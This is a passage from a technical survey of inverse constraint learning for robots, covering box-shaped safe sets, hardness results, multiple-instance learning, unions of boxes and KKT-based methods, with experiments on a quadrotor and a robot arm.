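k is guaranteed unsafe  if box(D ∪ {k}) contains every state of some unsafe trajectory
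k is undecided          otherwise
```

Every consistent safe box contains D, so it also contains box(D), and every state in box(D) is guaranteed safe. No state outside box(D) is guaranteed safe, because box(D) is itself consistent. It contains all the demonstrations and leaves out at least one state of every unsafe trajectory. If it contained a whole unsafe trajectory, so would every box containing D, and no box would fit the data.

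The argument for unsafe states is similar. Any safe box that contains both D and k also contains box(D ∪ {k}). If this smallest box contains a whole unsafe trajectory, so do all the others, and no consistent box contains k. If it doesn't, it is a consistent box in which k is safe.

A query therefore requires only comparisons. The 2019 paper reports 70,000 unsafe trajectories for the arm test. With up to six states per trajectory and two comparisons for each of the six coordinates, a query needs at most about five million comparisons. This number grows linearly with the dimension.

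Suppose the demonstrations cover x from 0 to 4 and y from 0 to 2. Under the rule, if an unsafe trajectory's only state outside this box is (5, 1), every state with x ≥ 5 is unsafe, whatever its y. On the arm, an unsafe trajectory that tilts the cup slightly too far but otherwise stays within the demonstrated ranges rules out all larger tilts in that direction, at every position.

Now suppose the trajectory leaves the box at two states, (5, 1) and (1, 3). Either could be the violation, so neither is guaranteed unsafe. But (5, 3) is guaranteed unsafe, even though no trajectory went there, because a safe box that extended to (5, 3) would contain both of the other states. The same holds for every state with x ≥ 5 and y ≥ 3. The line searches miss these corners because a search along one axis never enters them. If a trajectory leaves through two opposite faces, this argument can't show that any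 state is unsafe, because no single state lies beyond both faces.

The guaranteed-safe region depends only on the demonstrations being safe and the true safe set being a box, so it remains correct however far from optimal the person was. The unsafe labels do depend on optimality. If a safe trajectory mislabeled as unsafe lies entirely inside box(D), no box fits all the labels, and Chou and colleagues let the solver drop as few unsafe trajectories as possible. For a safe box, these are exactly the ones that lie entirely inside box(D), so this step needs no solver either.

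### How much a box covers, and what it assumes

Two demonstrated states at opposite corners are enough to recover a safe box in any number of dimensions, but randomly placed states recover much less of it as the dimension grows. If m states are drawn independently and uniformly from a d-dimensional box, the smallest box around them covers on average ((m − 1)/(m + 1))^d of its volume. The arm's seven demonstrations have 42 states in total, and that many random states would cover 75% of the box in six dimensions but only 6% in sixty (calculated here). Optimal demonstrations can cover more when minimizing the cost pushes them against the limits, as it did on the arm.

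The box assumption also removes a restriction that applied to the grid, where a learner could identify only the unsafe states in an outer shell, within one time step of the unsafe set's boundary. For a parameterized constraint, Chou and colleagues prove a looser limit, which is that a learner can identify an unsafe state only if the whole shell being unsafe would imply that the state is unsafe too. A box's shell determines its interior, so this limit doesn't rule out learning any part of a box. The demonstrations may still reveal less than the limit allows, but in a two-dimensional test in the journal version, Chou and colleagues recovered a square obstacle exactly from two demonstrations.

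The labels can be badly wrong if the safe set isn't a box. Suppose it is a ball of radius 1 in six dimensions, and the demonstrations reach the 12 points where the ball extends farthest along the axes. The smallest box around these points has sides of length 2 and a volume of 64, while the ball's volume is only 5.2. About 92% of the region labeled guaranteed safe is therefore unsafe, compared with 21% for a disc in two dimensions (calculated here). The demonstrations alone would never reveal the mistake, though an unsafe trajectory lying entirely inside the box would.

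### Safe sets that are closed under intersection

The derivation used only the fact that the intersection of any collection of boxes with a point in common is also a box. The same rule works for any class of safe sets with this property, once the smallest member of the class that contains the data replaces the smallest box (derived here). The rule is fast if we can quickly test whether that smallest member contains a given state.

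Convex sets are one such class. The smallest convex set containing the demonstrated states is their convex hull. A state lies in the hull if it is a weighted average of the demonstrated states, which a linear program can check in any dimension. Flat surfaces such as lines and planes are another such class. Unions of two boxes don't qualify, and neither do ellipsoids, because two ellipsoids usually overlap in a shape that isn't an ellipsoid.

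Easy computation doesn't imply good coverage. In the ball example, a learner that assumes only convexity makes no mistakes, because the hull of the 12 points lies inside the ball, but it covers only 1.7% of the ball's volume. The box learner covers the whole ball and wrongly adds a region more than 11 times the ball's volume.

Machine learning has long used the smallest box in this way. The lecture notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) present it as the standard strategy for learning a rectangle, and Haussler's 1986 algorithm builds one around individually labeled states. The strategy also works with grouped labels. Enlarging the safe box can only make an unsafe trajectory harder to explain, so the smallest box is the best candidate for every trajectory at once.

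### Why an unsafe box is hard

When the unsafe set is the box, a larger box is more likely to contain a state from each unsafe trajectory, but it is also more likely to contain a safe, demonstrated state. Neither the smallest nor the largest candidate is best on both counts, and the learner has to choose which state on each unsafe trajectory to treat as unsafe.

The first section's encoding of logical formulas relied on one state individually known to be unsafe. A second encoding, derived here, needs no such state. It starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause joins three terms with "or", and each term is a variable or its negation. Like satisfiability in general, 3-SAT is NP-complete.

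Give each variable one coordinate and its negation another. The unit vector of a term is the state with 1 in that term's coordinate and 0 elsewhere. The data are then as follows:

- Each clause becomes an unsafe trajectory through the unit vectors of its three terms.
- Each variable gives one safe state, the sum of its own unit vector and that of its negation.

With variables x, y and z, the six coordinates stand for x, not x, y, not y, z and not z, in that order. The clause "x or y or not z" becomes the trajectory through (1,0,0,0,0,0), (0,0,1,0,0,0) and (0,0,0,0,0,1). The safe states are (1,1,0,0,0,0), (0,0,1,1,0,0) and (0,0,0,0,1,1).

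Suppose an unsafe box fits the data, and call a term true if the box contains its unit vector. The box must contain a state from every trajectory, so every clause has a true term. A variable and its negation can't both be true, because a box that contains (1,0,0,0,0,0) and (0,1,0,0,0,0) also contains (1,1,0,0,0,0), which is safe. If neither is true, the variable can take either value. The box therefore gives a solution to the formula.

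Conversely, every solution to the formula gives a consistent box. The box runs from 0 to 1 on the coordinates of true terms and is fixed at 0 on the others, so it contains the unit vector of every true term and none of the safe states. A consistent box therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

Queries stay hard even when the learner knows that the consistent set isn't empty, as it does in practice because the true constraint fits the data. Showing this takes a small change to the encoding (also derived here), which adds a new coordinate w and puts its unit vector in every unsafe trajectory as a fourth state. A box that contains this unit vector and is 0 on all other coordinates now always fits. The unit vector is guaranteed unsafe exactly when no box fits the trajectories without containing it, and this happens exactly when the original formula has no solution.

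These worst cases, like the first section's encoding, arise only when the dimension grows, because in a fixed dimension the learner can list the candidate boxes. In six dimensions, the 3-SAT encoding without w can represent only three variables, so there are eight assignments to try.

Real demonstrations may also avoid the difficulty. If every unsafe trajectory differs from its demonstration at only one state, that state is known to be unsafe, and the smallest box around all such states gives the answer as quickly as it does for a safe box. This is another reason to sample short pieces of a trajectory where the dynamics allow it. The dynamics in the block-pushing test didn't, so the learner had the harder kind of data, but with only two dimensions and two demonstrations.

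### Learning rectangles from bags of examples

Machine learning researchers have studied almost the same problem under the name multiple-instance learning. The learner sees labeled bags of examples instead of labeled examples, and a bag is positive if at least one example in it is positive. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (Sabato and Tishby, 2011) traces the problem to drug design. A molecule can fold into several shapes and counts as active if any of them binds to the target, but an experiment doesn't reveal which one did. An unsafe trajectory corresponds to a positive bag and a demonstration to a negative one. Early work on multiple-instance learning assumed that the positive examples fill an axis-aligned box.

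*Approximating hyper-rectangles* (Auer, Long and Srinivasan, 1997) gives the main hardness result. It concerns PAC learning, in which the learner must, with high probability, find a rule that makes few mistakes on new bags. According to Sabato and Tishby's summary, an algorithm that could learn boxes from arbitrary bags in time polynomial in both the dimension and the bag size could also learn DNF formulas, which join groups of "and" conditions with "or". If the learner must output a DNF formula, this is possible only if randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly, which most researchers doubt.

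The 3-SAT encoding leads to the same conclusion for learners that must output a box (derived here). If bags are drawn at random from the encoded data, a learner whose error rate is lower than the probability of drawing any single bag must classify every bag correctly, so its box solves the formula.

This argument doesn't cover a learner that may output any rule, not just a box. Alekhnovich, Braverman and colleagues (2007) showed that DNF formulas remain hard to learn when the output may be an "or" of weighted thresholds. In 2011, Sabato and Tishby described learning DNF formulas with any output rule as unsolved. Daniely and Vardi (2021) strengthened the evidence that it is hard in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, which derives hardness from a well-studied assumption in cryptography.

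*PAC Learning Axis-Aligned Rectangles with Respect to Product Distributions from Multiple-Instance Examples* (Long and Tan, 1998) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the case where the examples within a bag are independent random draws and their coordinates are also independent. Its running time grows with the fifth power of the dimension, the twelfth power of the bag size and the twentieth power of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error rate. For six dimensions, six states per bag and an error rate of 10%, that is about 10^33 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

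Auer, Long and Srinivasan removed the requirement of independent coordinates, according to a later paper by Auer. Blum and Kalai, in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples*, then reduced the number of bags needed to roughly d²r/ε² for bags of size r, or about 22,000 in the same example. But the states on a trajectory aren't independent, since each one follows from the last, so these algorithms have no guarantee for robot data.

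The obstacle for dependent bags is computation rather than data. Sabato and Tishby prove that the number of bags needed grows only logarithmically with bag size, whatever the class. They also give an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in bag size, provided there is a fast learner for single examples that can handle some wrong positive labels. For boxes, they know of no such learner that runs in time polynomial in the dimension.

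Even a perfect classifier of bags may be little help in classifying single states. Sabato and Tishby point out that if every bag contains one positive and one negative example, all bags are positive and the labels can't be used to distinguish the two kinds of example. A robot's planner needs the guaranteed regions to determine which states to avoid, and PAC learning doesn't provide them.

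## Unions of boxes when their number is unknown

Three boxes together can cover a U-shaped obstacle exactly. If the learner knows how many boxes to use, the mixed-integer program for one box extends to several. Every demonstrated state must lie outside all of them, and every unsafe trajectory must have a state inside at least one. Usually nobody knows the number in advance, so Chou and colleagues start with one box and add another each time the solver proves that no arrangement fits the data. They chose boxes because enough small ones can approximate any open set and a mixed-integer program handles unions of boxes easily.

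### Adding boxes until the data fit

The line from the first section illustrates the procedure (this example is worked out here). With 2 and 9 safe and 5 and 6 unsafe, one interval fits the data. The learner guarantees that [5, 6] is unsafe and that everything up to 2 and from 9 on is safe.

A new demonstration then passes through 5.5. No single interval contains 5 and 6 but not 5.5, so the learner switches to two intervals. One must contain 5 and lie between 2 and 5.5, and the other must contain 6 and lie between 5.5 and 9. The outer stretches are still guaranteed safe, but the guaranteed-unsafe region shrinks from the whole of [5, 6] to the two points 5 and 6. New data can't shrink a guaranteed region when the class of constraints is fixed, but here adding an interval enlarges the class.

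The number of boxes at which the procedure stops is a lower bound on the number that the true unsafe set needs. The true set fits the data, so if it consisted of fewer boxes, the solver would have found a fit earlier.

If the labels are correct and boxes can be arbitrarily small, the incremental procedure always stops (derived here). Every unsafe trajectory has at least one undemonstrated state, and a box can shrink until it covers that state alone, so one box per unsafe trajectory always fits. But adding boxes can also hide mistakes. If a poor demonstration leads the learner to label a safe trajectory as unsafe, a learner limited to one box might find that no box fits, which would reveal the error. The incremental procedure instead adds a box around one of the trajectory's safe states.

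### A U-shaped obstacle and a diagonal one

Chou and colleagues tested the procedure on two obstacles in the plane, with a point that can move in any direction up to a maximum step length:

| | U-shaped obstacle | Diagonal obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes needed to match the obstacle | 3 | no finite number |
| Demonstrations | 6 | 4 |
| Boxes needed to fit all the data | 3 | 6 |
| Longest step | 0.5 | 1 |
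| Sampling time per demonstration | about 15 seconds | about 10 seconds |
| Solving time | about 40 seconds | 15 to 20 seconds |

After two demonstrations of the U, two boxes were enough to fit the data. They covered too much, so the learner labeled some safe states as guaranteed unsafe and its accuracy fell. After the third demonstration, two boxes no longer fit the data. With three boxes, the labels became correct again, but coverage fell because the possible three-box unions disagreed about more states.

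After six demonstrations, the solver returned an arrangement that matched the U exactly. The guaranteed-unsafe region still didn't fill the U, because other arrangements also fit the demonstrations. Chou and colleagues note that more demonstrations might not be enough to fill it. With such short steps, unsafe trajectories can't reveal some parts of the U, even under the box assumption.

The grid method made no errors on the U but had low coverage, since it labels only cells that some trajectory has visited. A small neural network was less accurate on unsafe states and misclassified some of the U's corners.

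Chou and colleagues had chosen these six demonstrations to be informative. When they repeated the test with 35 random pairs of start and goal, coverage grew more slowly, but accuracy hardly changed. The new paths crossed much of the safe area, so the guaranteed-safe region was larger. The guaranteed-unsafe region was smaller because many of the paths never came near the obstacle and so yielded few unsafe trajectories.

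The diagonal obstacle is harder because no finite number of boxes with horizontal and vertical sides can reproduce its slanted edge. Finitely many boxes are still enough to fit a finite set of data, and the procedure stopped at 3, 5, 6 and 6 boxes after one, two, three and four demonstrations. Its coverage was far better than the grid's. The grid's cells straddle the slanted edge, so it made errors on unsafe states, though none on safe ones.

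The neural network was about as accurate as the boxes on this obstacle. Chou and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that boxes fit a diagonal poorly, and the network has no bias toward box shapes. The second is that a point moving freely in two dimensions yields plenty of unsafe trajectories to train on, which is less likely in higher dimensions or with restrictive dynamics.

The number of boxes is also small, at six, because the obstacle is two-dimensional. A slanted wall in six dimensions extends in five directions, so we estimate that covering it with about six boxes per direction would take roughly 6^5, or 7,776, boxes.

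### What happens with too many boxes or too few

Chou and colleagues prove that the guarantees hold if the learner uses at least as many boxes as the true unsafe set needs. The extra boxes can be empty, so the true set is still among the constraints that must agree on whether a state is safe.

With too few boxes, the guarantees can be false. Chou and colleagues prove this with a set that needs two boxes and two known unsafe states at opposite corners. The following version adds numbers. Each mark is a unit square, with X for unsafe and o for safe:

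```
o  o  X
o  o  o
X  o  o
```

The bottom left and top right squares of the picture are known to be unsafe. Any single box containing both covers the whole picture, so a learner that assumes the unsafe region is one box reports all nine squares as guaranteed unsafe, although seven are safe. If the unsafe region were two unit cubes at opposite corners of a six-dimensional cube of side 3, 727/729 of the reported region would be safe.

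A demonstration through any of the seven safe squares would correct the mistake, because one box would no longer fit and the procedure would move on to two boxes. Until then, the mistake cannot be detected from the data.

Another part of the theorem on too few boxes is that every box in a consistent arrangement overlaps the true unsafe set. The proof is by contradiction. If a box missed the true set, the learner could delete it and still fit the data, but the procedure had already ruled out any smaller number of boxes.

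This proof appears to have a gap. A box that misses the true unsafe set may still be needed to explain an unsafe trajectory, because it covers a safe state on that trajectory. In a counterexample derived here, 2 and 9 are safe, a trajectory through 5 and 7 is unsafe, and the true unsafe set consists of [7, 8] and [12, 13]. The single interval [5, 5] fits the data and touches neither piece. The claim holds if every undemonstrated state on the unsafe trajectories is truly unsafe, as when each unsafe trajectory departs from its demonstration at only one state.

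### Why data can't give an upper bound

Chou and colleagues point out that data alone can't provide a number of boxes that is certain to be large enough, because part of the constraint may never have affected any demonstration.

To see why, take any unsafe set that fits the data and add a small box where no demonstration goes. The demonstrations still avoid the unsafe set, and they are still optimal because removing alternatives can't make a better one available. A demonstrator facing the larger unsafe set could therefore have produced the same data. More boxes can be added in the same way, so every number of boxes above the minimum also fits the data.

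An upper bound on the number of boxes must come from outside knowledge, such as a count of the objects in the room. Chou and colleagues note that even a very loose bound keeps the labels correct, although the guaranteed regions may be small. Alternatively, the learner can keep using the smallest number of boxes that fits the demonstrations. As demonstrations cover the space, this number approaches the true one, so the labels become reliable in the limit.

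### What one spare box costs

If the learner allows one more box than the data need, and boxes can be arbitrarily small, only the demonstrated states are guaranteed safe (derived here). For any state k that no demonstration has visited, we can start with any arrangement that fits the data without the spare box and add the spare box on k alone. The new arrangement also fits the data, because no demonstration passes through the added box, and it makes k unsafe.

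This is why state 1 lost its guarantee in the first section, when the learner allowed two intervals although one was enough.

Knowing the true number of boxes doesn't help if the data can be fitted with fewer. For example, a learner that knows there are three obstacles but has seen evidence of only two must allow for the third being anywhere. Without a minimum box size, the learner can extrapolate safe labels only by using the smallest number of boxes that fits the data, and the theorem covers that choice only if the demonstrations already show that every box is needed.

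The guaranteed-unsafe region can remain when there is one spare box, but enough spare boxes remove every guaranteed-unsafe state that no trajectory visits. The following argument, also derived here, shows how many are enough. Suppose a box in d dimensions contains such a state k. For each axis, take the part of the box below k and the part above k, both stopping just short of k. Together, the 2d parts contain every labeled state that was in the box, because each of those states differs from k on at least one axis. None of the parts contains k, so k could be safe.

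A learner with 2d boxes for every box the data require can therefore guarantee only states that some trajectory has visited. The U requires 3 boxes, so this happens with 12, which someone might well choose as a cautious bound. Neither guaranteed region would then have any area, because only finitely many states have been visited.

If the learner allows one box per unsafe trajectory, it can no longer prove that most of the visited states are unsafe either. A state k could be safe if every unsafe trajectory contains another undemonstrated state, because tiny boxes around those other states would make all the trajectories unsafe without covering k. So k is provably unsafe only if it is the sole undemonstrated state on some unsafe trajectory. This is the rule for grid cells applied to single states, so the box assumption no longer adds any information.

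### Requiring a minimum size

The learner can extrapolate again if it is given a minimum side length s for every box. A spare box can then make k unsafe only if a box with sides of length s fits around k without containing a demonstrated state. If no such box fits, k is guaranteed safe however many boxes the learner allows (derived here).

Suppose s is 1.25, and two demonstrations run along parallel horizontal lines 1 unit apart, with a state recorded every 0.5. Any 1.25 by 1.25 box that reaches into the strip between the lines crosses at least one of them, and the stretch of line it covers contains a recorded state. The strip is therefore guaranteed safe, except near its ends.

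A minimum size can also extend the guaranteed-unsafe region. On the line, suppose 2 and 9 are safe, 5 is unsafe, and every interval is at least 4 long. An interval that contains 5 and fits between 2 and 9 must start before 5 and end after 6, so all of [5, 6] is guaranteed unsafe. This follows from one unsafe label and holds for any number of intervals.

In high dimensions, this remedy requires many demonstrations. Guaranteeing that a whole region is safe requires a demonstrated state in every minimum-size box that fits inside it. For a region ten box-widths across, that takes on the order of 100 states in two dimensions and a million in six. A grid with cells of width s would have about as many cells, although the boxes don't have to align with a grid.

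For the diagonal obstacle, Chou and colleagues required each box to be at least 1.25 by 1.25. A bar at 45 degrees must be about 1.77 wide to contain a box of that size. If the bar is narrower, any arrangement of boxes that covers part of it also covers some safe states outside it, which then count as unsafe.

A minimum size that is too large can also make the learner label unsafe states as safe. If a pole 0.5 wide stands in the strip between the two demonstrations above, the learner still reports the strip as safe. The learner can detect the mistake if an unsafe trajectory's only undemonstrated states lie in the strip, because no number of boxes then fits the data. Data can therefore refute a minimum size but can't confirm it, since a thin obstacle may stand where no demonstration has had to avoid it.

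### Counting switches and duplicate solutions

A single unsafe box in d dimensions requires 2d switches for each demonstrated state and one for each state on an unsafe trajectory. With N boxes, both counts grow by a factor of N (derived here), because a demonstrated state must lie outside every box and a state on an unsafe trajectory could lie in any of them.

The data for the U included 7,800 unsafe trajectories. Suppose each has three undemonstrated states and the demonstrations have 60 states in total. Three boxes then require 70,200 switches for the unsafe trajectories and 720 for the demonstrations. In six dimensions, the demonstrations would require 2,160 switches, while the number for the unsafe trajectories would stay the same. With this mix of data, an additional box adds far more switches than an additional dimension does. However, each switch for an unsafe trajectory controls 2d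 inequalities, so the number of these inequalities grows in proportion to the dimension.

The search space also contains many copies of each arrangement of boxes, because renumbering the boxes changes the variables but not the unsafe set. N different boxes can be numbered in N! ways, which is 6 for three boxes and 720 for six. The copies matter little when the solver only has to find one arrangement that fits, but the incremental procedure also relies on proofs that no arrangement with fewer boxes fits. To show that the diagonal needed six boxes, the solver had to rule out five, and every arrangement of five different boxes appears 120 times.

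A simple fix is to number the boxes by their lower limit on the first axis, from smallest to largest. This adds N − 1 inequalities and doesn't exclude any union of boxes. Some duplicates remain, because different sets of boxes can form the same union. For example, the two arms of a U can stop at the top of the base or run down through it.

### Two boxes are already hard to fit

When every state has its own label, the smallest box around the unsafe states is enough to tell whether one box fits. There is no such shortcut for two boxes. In 1988, Pitt and Valiant proved in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* that it is NP-hard to decide whether a DNF formula with two terms fits a list of labeled examples. A term is a list of conditions joined by "and", each fixing one variable to true (1) or false (0). The assignments that satisfy a term are the corners of the unit cube that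 lie in a box where the fixed variables are constant and the others range from 0 to 1. A two-term formula joins its terms with "or", so it corresponds to a union of two boxes.

The proof uses the set-splitting problem, which asks whether one can color the elements of a set with two colors so that no subset on a given list is all one color. The translation into boxes is as follows:

- Each element gets one axis and one unsafe state, with 0 on that axis and 1 on all the others.
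- Each subset gets one safe state, with 0 on the axes of its elements and 1 on the others.

Suppose the elements are 1, 2 and 3, and the subsets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The unsafe states are (0,1,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,0), and the safe states are (0,0,1) and (1,0,0). Coloring 1 and 3 red and 2 blue splits both subsets and gives two boxes that contain no safe state. The red box fixes the second coordinate at 1 and leaves the other two free, so it contains the unsafe states of elements 1 and 3. The blue box leaves only the second coordinate free and contains the unsafe state of element 2.

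Conversely, any two boxes that fit give a coloring in which each element takes the color of a box that contains its unsafe state. If all the elements of a subset had the same color, one box would contain all their unsafe states. That box would then stretch from 0 to 1 on each of the subset's axes and so would contain the subset's safe state, which is not allowed.

If the list also includes {1, 3}, two colors are not enough, and the learner needs a third box. Finding the smallest number of boxes therefore includes this coloring problem, for which no fast algorithm is known, even when the learner knows which state on a trajectory is unsafe.

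Allowing more boxes doesn't always make the search easy. Pitt and Valiant prove that, unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly, no efficient algorithm can learn formulas of k terms for any k ≥ 4, even if its answer may have up to 2k − 3 terms. For k = 6, the answer may have up to nine terms.

They also show that using a different kind of formula, called k-CNF, avoids the difficulty. A k-CNF formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins at most k conditions with "or". Any formula with k terms can be rewritten as a k-CNF formula, with one clause for each way of choosing one condition from every term. An efficient algorithm for learning k-CNF formulas already existed.

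The same rewriting works for boxes, with faces in place of conditions. The labels stay correct because the larger class contains the true set, but with continuous coordinates the method loses nearly all coverage (derived here). For two boxes, the clauses include "x is below c or x is above c", with an arbitrarily narrow gap around c. Adding this clause to an unsafe set makes every state with x = c safe, and the set still fits the data if no labeled state has that value of x. The guaranteed-unsafe region therefore has no volume. With true-or-false variables, some coverage can remain, because each variable has only two values and labeled states often share them.

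Pitt and Valiant's result depends on the dimension growing. If the dimension d and the number of boxes N are both fixed, the learner can list all candidates in polynomial time, although the exponent is 2dN. If the number of boxes isn't fixed, the problem is hard even in the plane. Cardinal, Dallant and Iacono (2021), in *Approximability of (Simultaneous) Class Cover for Boxes*, study the smallest number of boxes needed to cover all the red points in a plane and none of the blue ones. Finding this number was already known to be NP-hard, and they prove that even approximating it within a factor of 1 + 1/260 is NP-hard.

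Their proof encodes vertex cover, the problem of touching every line with as few dots as possible, which appeared in the grid section. Each dot becomes a vertical lane. Each line becomes three red points, one in the lane of each dot it connects and one between those lanes. Blue points ensure that a box covering the middle point can cover at most one of the outer two. Each line therefore needs one box for its middle point, and at least one of its two lanes needs a box running the lane's full length. The smallest number of boxes equals the number of lines plus the size of the smallest vertex cover.

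Cardinal and colleagues also cite a fast algorithm whose number of boxes exceeds the minimum by at most a logarithmic factor. That would be good enough for summarizing data but not for the incremental procedure, because if the estimate is even one box too high, only the demonstrated states are guaranteed safe, unless the learner can also assume a minimum size.

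## Optimality conditions in place of sampled unsafe trajectories

Sampling methods need thousands of unsafe trajectories, and each one adds 0-1 variables to the consistency check. In 2020, Chou and colleagues replaced sampling with the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are equations and inequalities that a locally optimal solution of a constrained problem must satisfy. A demonstration is locally optimal if no small change that respects the constraints would lower its cost. The learner keeps every constraint under which the demonstrations satisfy the KKT conditions.

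### Reading a limit off one demonstration

The two most important conditions are stationarity and complementarity. Stationarity means that wherever a small change to the demonstration would lower the cost, some constraint pushes back with equal strength. Complementarity means that a constraint can push only if the demonstration touches it.

As an example made up here, suppose a driver minimizes (v − 50)², where v is the speed, under an unknown speed limit c. The driver goes at 30. The learner introduces a multiplier λ ≥ 0, which measures how strongly the limit pushes:

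```
stationarity      2(v − 50) + λ = 0      at v = 30, this gives λ = 40
complementarity   λ (c − v) = 0          since λ is not 0, c = 30
```

The limit must therefore be exactly 30. A sampler would draw speeds the driver would prefer to 30, such as 31 or 40, and label them unsafe, which would show only that the limit lies between 30 and the lowest speed sampled. If the driver had driven at 50, λ would be 0 and any limit of 50 or more would fit.

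For a trajectory, stationarity gives one equation for each component of each state and control. Known constraints, such as the dynamics, also have multipliers. Because the trajectory is recorded, the gradients of a known cost and of the known constraints are fixed numbers, and the known constraints' multipliers enter the equations linearly.

### Complementarity as a 0-1 choice

The product λ(c − v) contains two unknowns, λ and c, so a mixed-integer linear program can't use it directly. But the equation only requires one of the two factors to be zero, and a switch z can choose which:

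```
0 ≤ λ ≤ M z
0 ≤ c − v ≤ M (1 − z)
z ∈ {0, 1}
```

If z = 1, the demonstration touches the limit, and if z = 0, the limit's multiplier is zero. This simplified version uses one binary variable for each limit, while Chou and colleagues use two.

For an unsafe box, the sampling program uses one switch per face for each demonstrated state, while the KKT program uses four. As in the sampling program, one marks a face that the state lies beyond. Two more handle complementarity, and the fourth determines whether the face's multiplier counts in the stationarity equation. A box in d dimensions has 2d faces, so the KKT program needs 8d switches per box for each demonstrated state.

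For the U-shaped obstacle, with three boxes and 60 demonstrated states, the totals compare with the previous section's count as follows (calculated here):

| Dimensions | Switches with sampled trajectories | Switches with KKT conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70,920 | 2,880 |
| 6 | 72,360 | 8,640 |

Doubling the number of time steps, demonstrations, boxes or dimensions doubles the number of KKT switches. Chou and colleagues list the growth with demonstrations as a shortcoming, because even uninformative demonstrations enlarge the program. However, a smaller program isn't always faster to solve.

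### When one unknown multiplies another

The stationarity condition multiplies each unknown multiplier by the gradient of its constraint. If the unknown parameters only shift the constraint's faces, as the limits of a box do, the gradient doesn't depend on them. In the driving example, the derivative of v − c with respect to v is 1 for any limit c.

For an unsafe box, one product remains, between a face's multiplier λ and the switch q that decides whether it counts. The program replaces this product with a new variable r:

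```
−M q ≤ r ≤ M q
λ − M (1 − q) ≤ r ≤ λ + M (1 − q)
```

If q = 0, the first line forces r to be 0, and if q = 1, the second line forces r to equal λ. The replacement is exact when M is large enough, so it does not change the consistent set.

An ellipse with unknown axis lengths is harder because its gradient depends on those lengths. The stationarity condition then contains a product of two continuous unknowns, which has no exact linear replacement. Chou and colleagues replace the product with a new variable and require it to be zero only when the multiplier is zero. Where a demonstration touches the ellipse, the relaxed program still requires the boundary to pass through that state, but no longer requires the boundary to have the correct orientation there.

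This relaxation enlarges the consistent set, because every constraint that satisfies the original equations also satisfies the relaxed ones. Since more constraints must agree, the guaranteed regions can shrink, but they remain correct. The program can only answer queries about states, so it can't recover the ellipse's parameters. In a test with a robot arm that had to avoid an elliptical area, queries recovered both regions completely from two demonstrations, taking an average of 0.073 seconds each.

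For demonstrations that aren't quite locally optimal, a different relaxation minimizes the total violation of stationarity and complementarity instead of requiring it to be zero. This gives up the guarantee, because no general rule relates a demonstration's excess cost to how much it violates the conditions. The sampling methods, by contrast, can allow for a known percentage of excess cost.

### When the cost is uncertain

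Sampling requires the exact cost function to determine which trajectories have lower cost. The KKT program can instead treat the cost weights as additional unknowns, provided the cost is linear in them. A state is then guaranteed safe or unsafe only if it is so under every permitted combination of weights and constraints.

How much this uncertainty matters depends more on what behavior the weights can explain than on how many weights there are. In a two-dimensional test, Chou and colleagues let two weights on squared movement range from −5 to 5, and the learner recovered nothing. Negative weights mean that the demonstrator prefers a longer path, which explains the detours without any obstacle. With 20 weights that all had to be positive, the learner recovered the safe and unsafe sets completely.

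### Twenty-three unknown limits on a quadrotor

The largest test has a simulated quadrotor carrying a delicate load between buildings. The paper describes the constraint space as having 23 dimensions, but 23 is the number of unknown parameters. The constraints themselves apply in smaller, separate spaces:

| Constraint | Unknown parameters |
|---|---|
| Two buildings to avoid, each a box standing on the ground | 10 |
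| Lower and upper limits on three angles | 6 |
| Lower and upper limits on three angular velocities | 6 |
| Maximum size of the control input | 1 |

By the count above, this takes at most 74 switches per time step in each demonstration, or 444 across all six for each time step they all contain (calculated here).

An optimizer computed the six demonstrations by minimizing squared changes in position and angular velocity, with all six weights equal to 1. The learner received only a range for each weight, from 0.01 to 3. It began with one box for each constraint and added a second building when one box couldn't explain the demonstrations. Finding a set of parameters consistent with all six demonstrations took 19.4 seconds on a laptop.

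Queries were slower. Checking one state took 26.6 seconds on average, and finding a whole guaranteed cube took 43 seconds. Checking a grid of 8,000 positions, 20 per axis, would take about 59 hours (calculated here), so it makes sense to extract cubes and give them to a planner.

Chou and colleagues compared this with their 2019 sampling method, which they gave the exact cost. The two did about equally well on some simple constraints, such as the safe ranges for angular velocity and control, but the sampling method did worse on the buildings and on the unsafe sets. An unsafe trajectory might have hit a building, tilted too far or turned too fast, and with this many unknown constraints it was often impossible to tell which from the samples. The method's accuracy fluctuated as demonstrations were added, because new data could make the solver attribute unsafe trajectories to a different constraint.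 The quadrotor's dynamics also made sampling hard, as in the 2019 test.

A second test used five human demonstrations of a robot arm serving drinks, with 15 unknown parameters. The whole arm had to avoid the furniture and keep its distance from the customer, so the learner tracked 18 points along the arm. Tracking these points would multiply the variables in the sampling program by 18, which limited how many trajectories the program could use, and it failed to identify the bar top and cabinet as unsafe. The KKT program took 17.2 seconds and recovered both regions completely. This result isn't guaranteed, though, because the human demonstrations weren't exactly locally optimal.

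### What local optimality leaves open

Local optimality can reveal much less than global optimality. In the grid section's example, a point moves from (0, 0) to (2, 0) through (1, 1), and global optimality implies that the whole disc of radius 1 around (1, 0) is unsafe. An unsafe box that contains this disc must have sides of at least 2.

If the route is only locally optimal, a box with almost no height can explain it, as long as the box's top edge runs through (1, 1) and blocks small downward moves. The guaranteed-unsafe region therefore has no area. Chou and colleagues show the same effect in a test with two demonstrations.

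The KKT program is weaker still, because it doesn't check that the chosen face extends as far as the state (derived here). It would also accept a box between x = 5 and x = 6 with its top at height 1, which blocks nothing. Accepting these extra boxes reduces coverage but doesn't make any label wrong.

Chou and colleagues prove that if a learner can identify a state as unsafe from locally optimal demonstrations, it can also do so from globally optimal ones. A globally optimal demonstration satisfies the local conditions and rules out further constraints. But the proof assumes that the sampler has found every trajectory with a lower objective value than the demonstration. In the quadrotor test, the sampler fell far short of this, and the local method learned more.

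The weaker assumption is also more likely to be true. Suppose a person walks around the left side of a table when the right side is shorter and equally safe. A learner that assumes global optimality would wrongly label the shorter route unsafe. Assuming only local optimality avoids this error, because no small change turns one route into the other.

The KKT conditions require differentiable formulas for the dynamics, the cost and the constraints. The sampling methods need only a simulator, so the KKT method couldn't have replaced them in the block-pushing test.

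### Several agents that avoid one another

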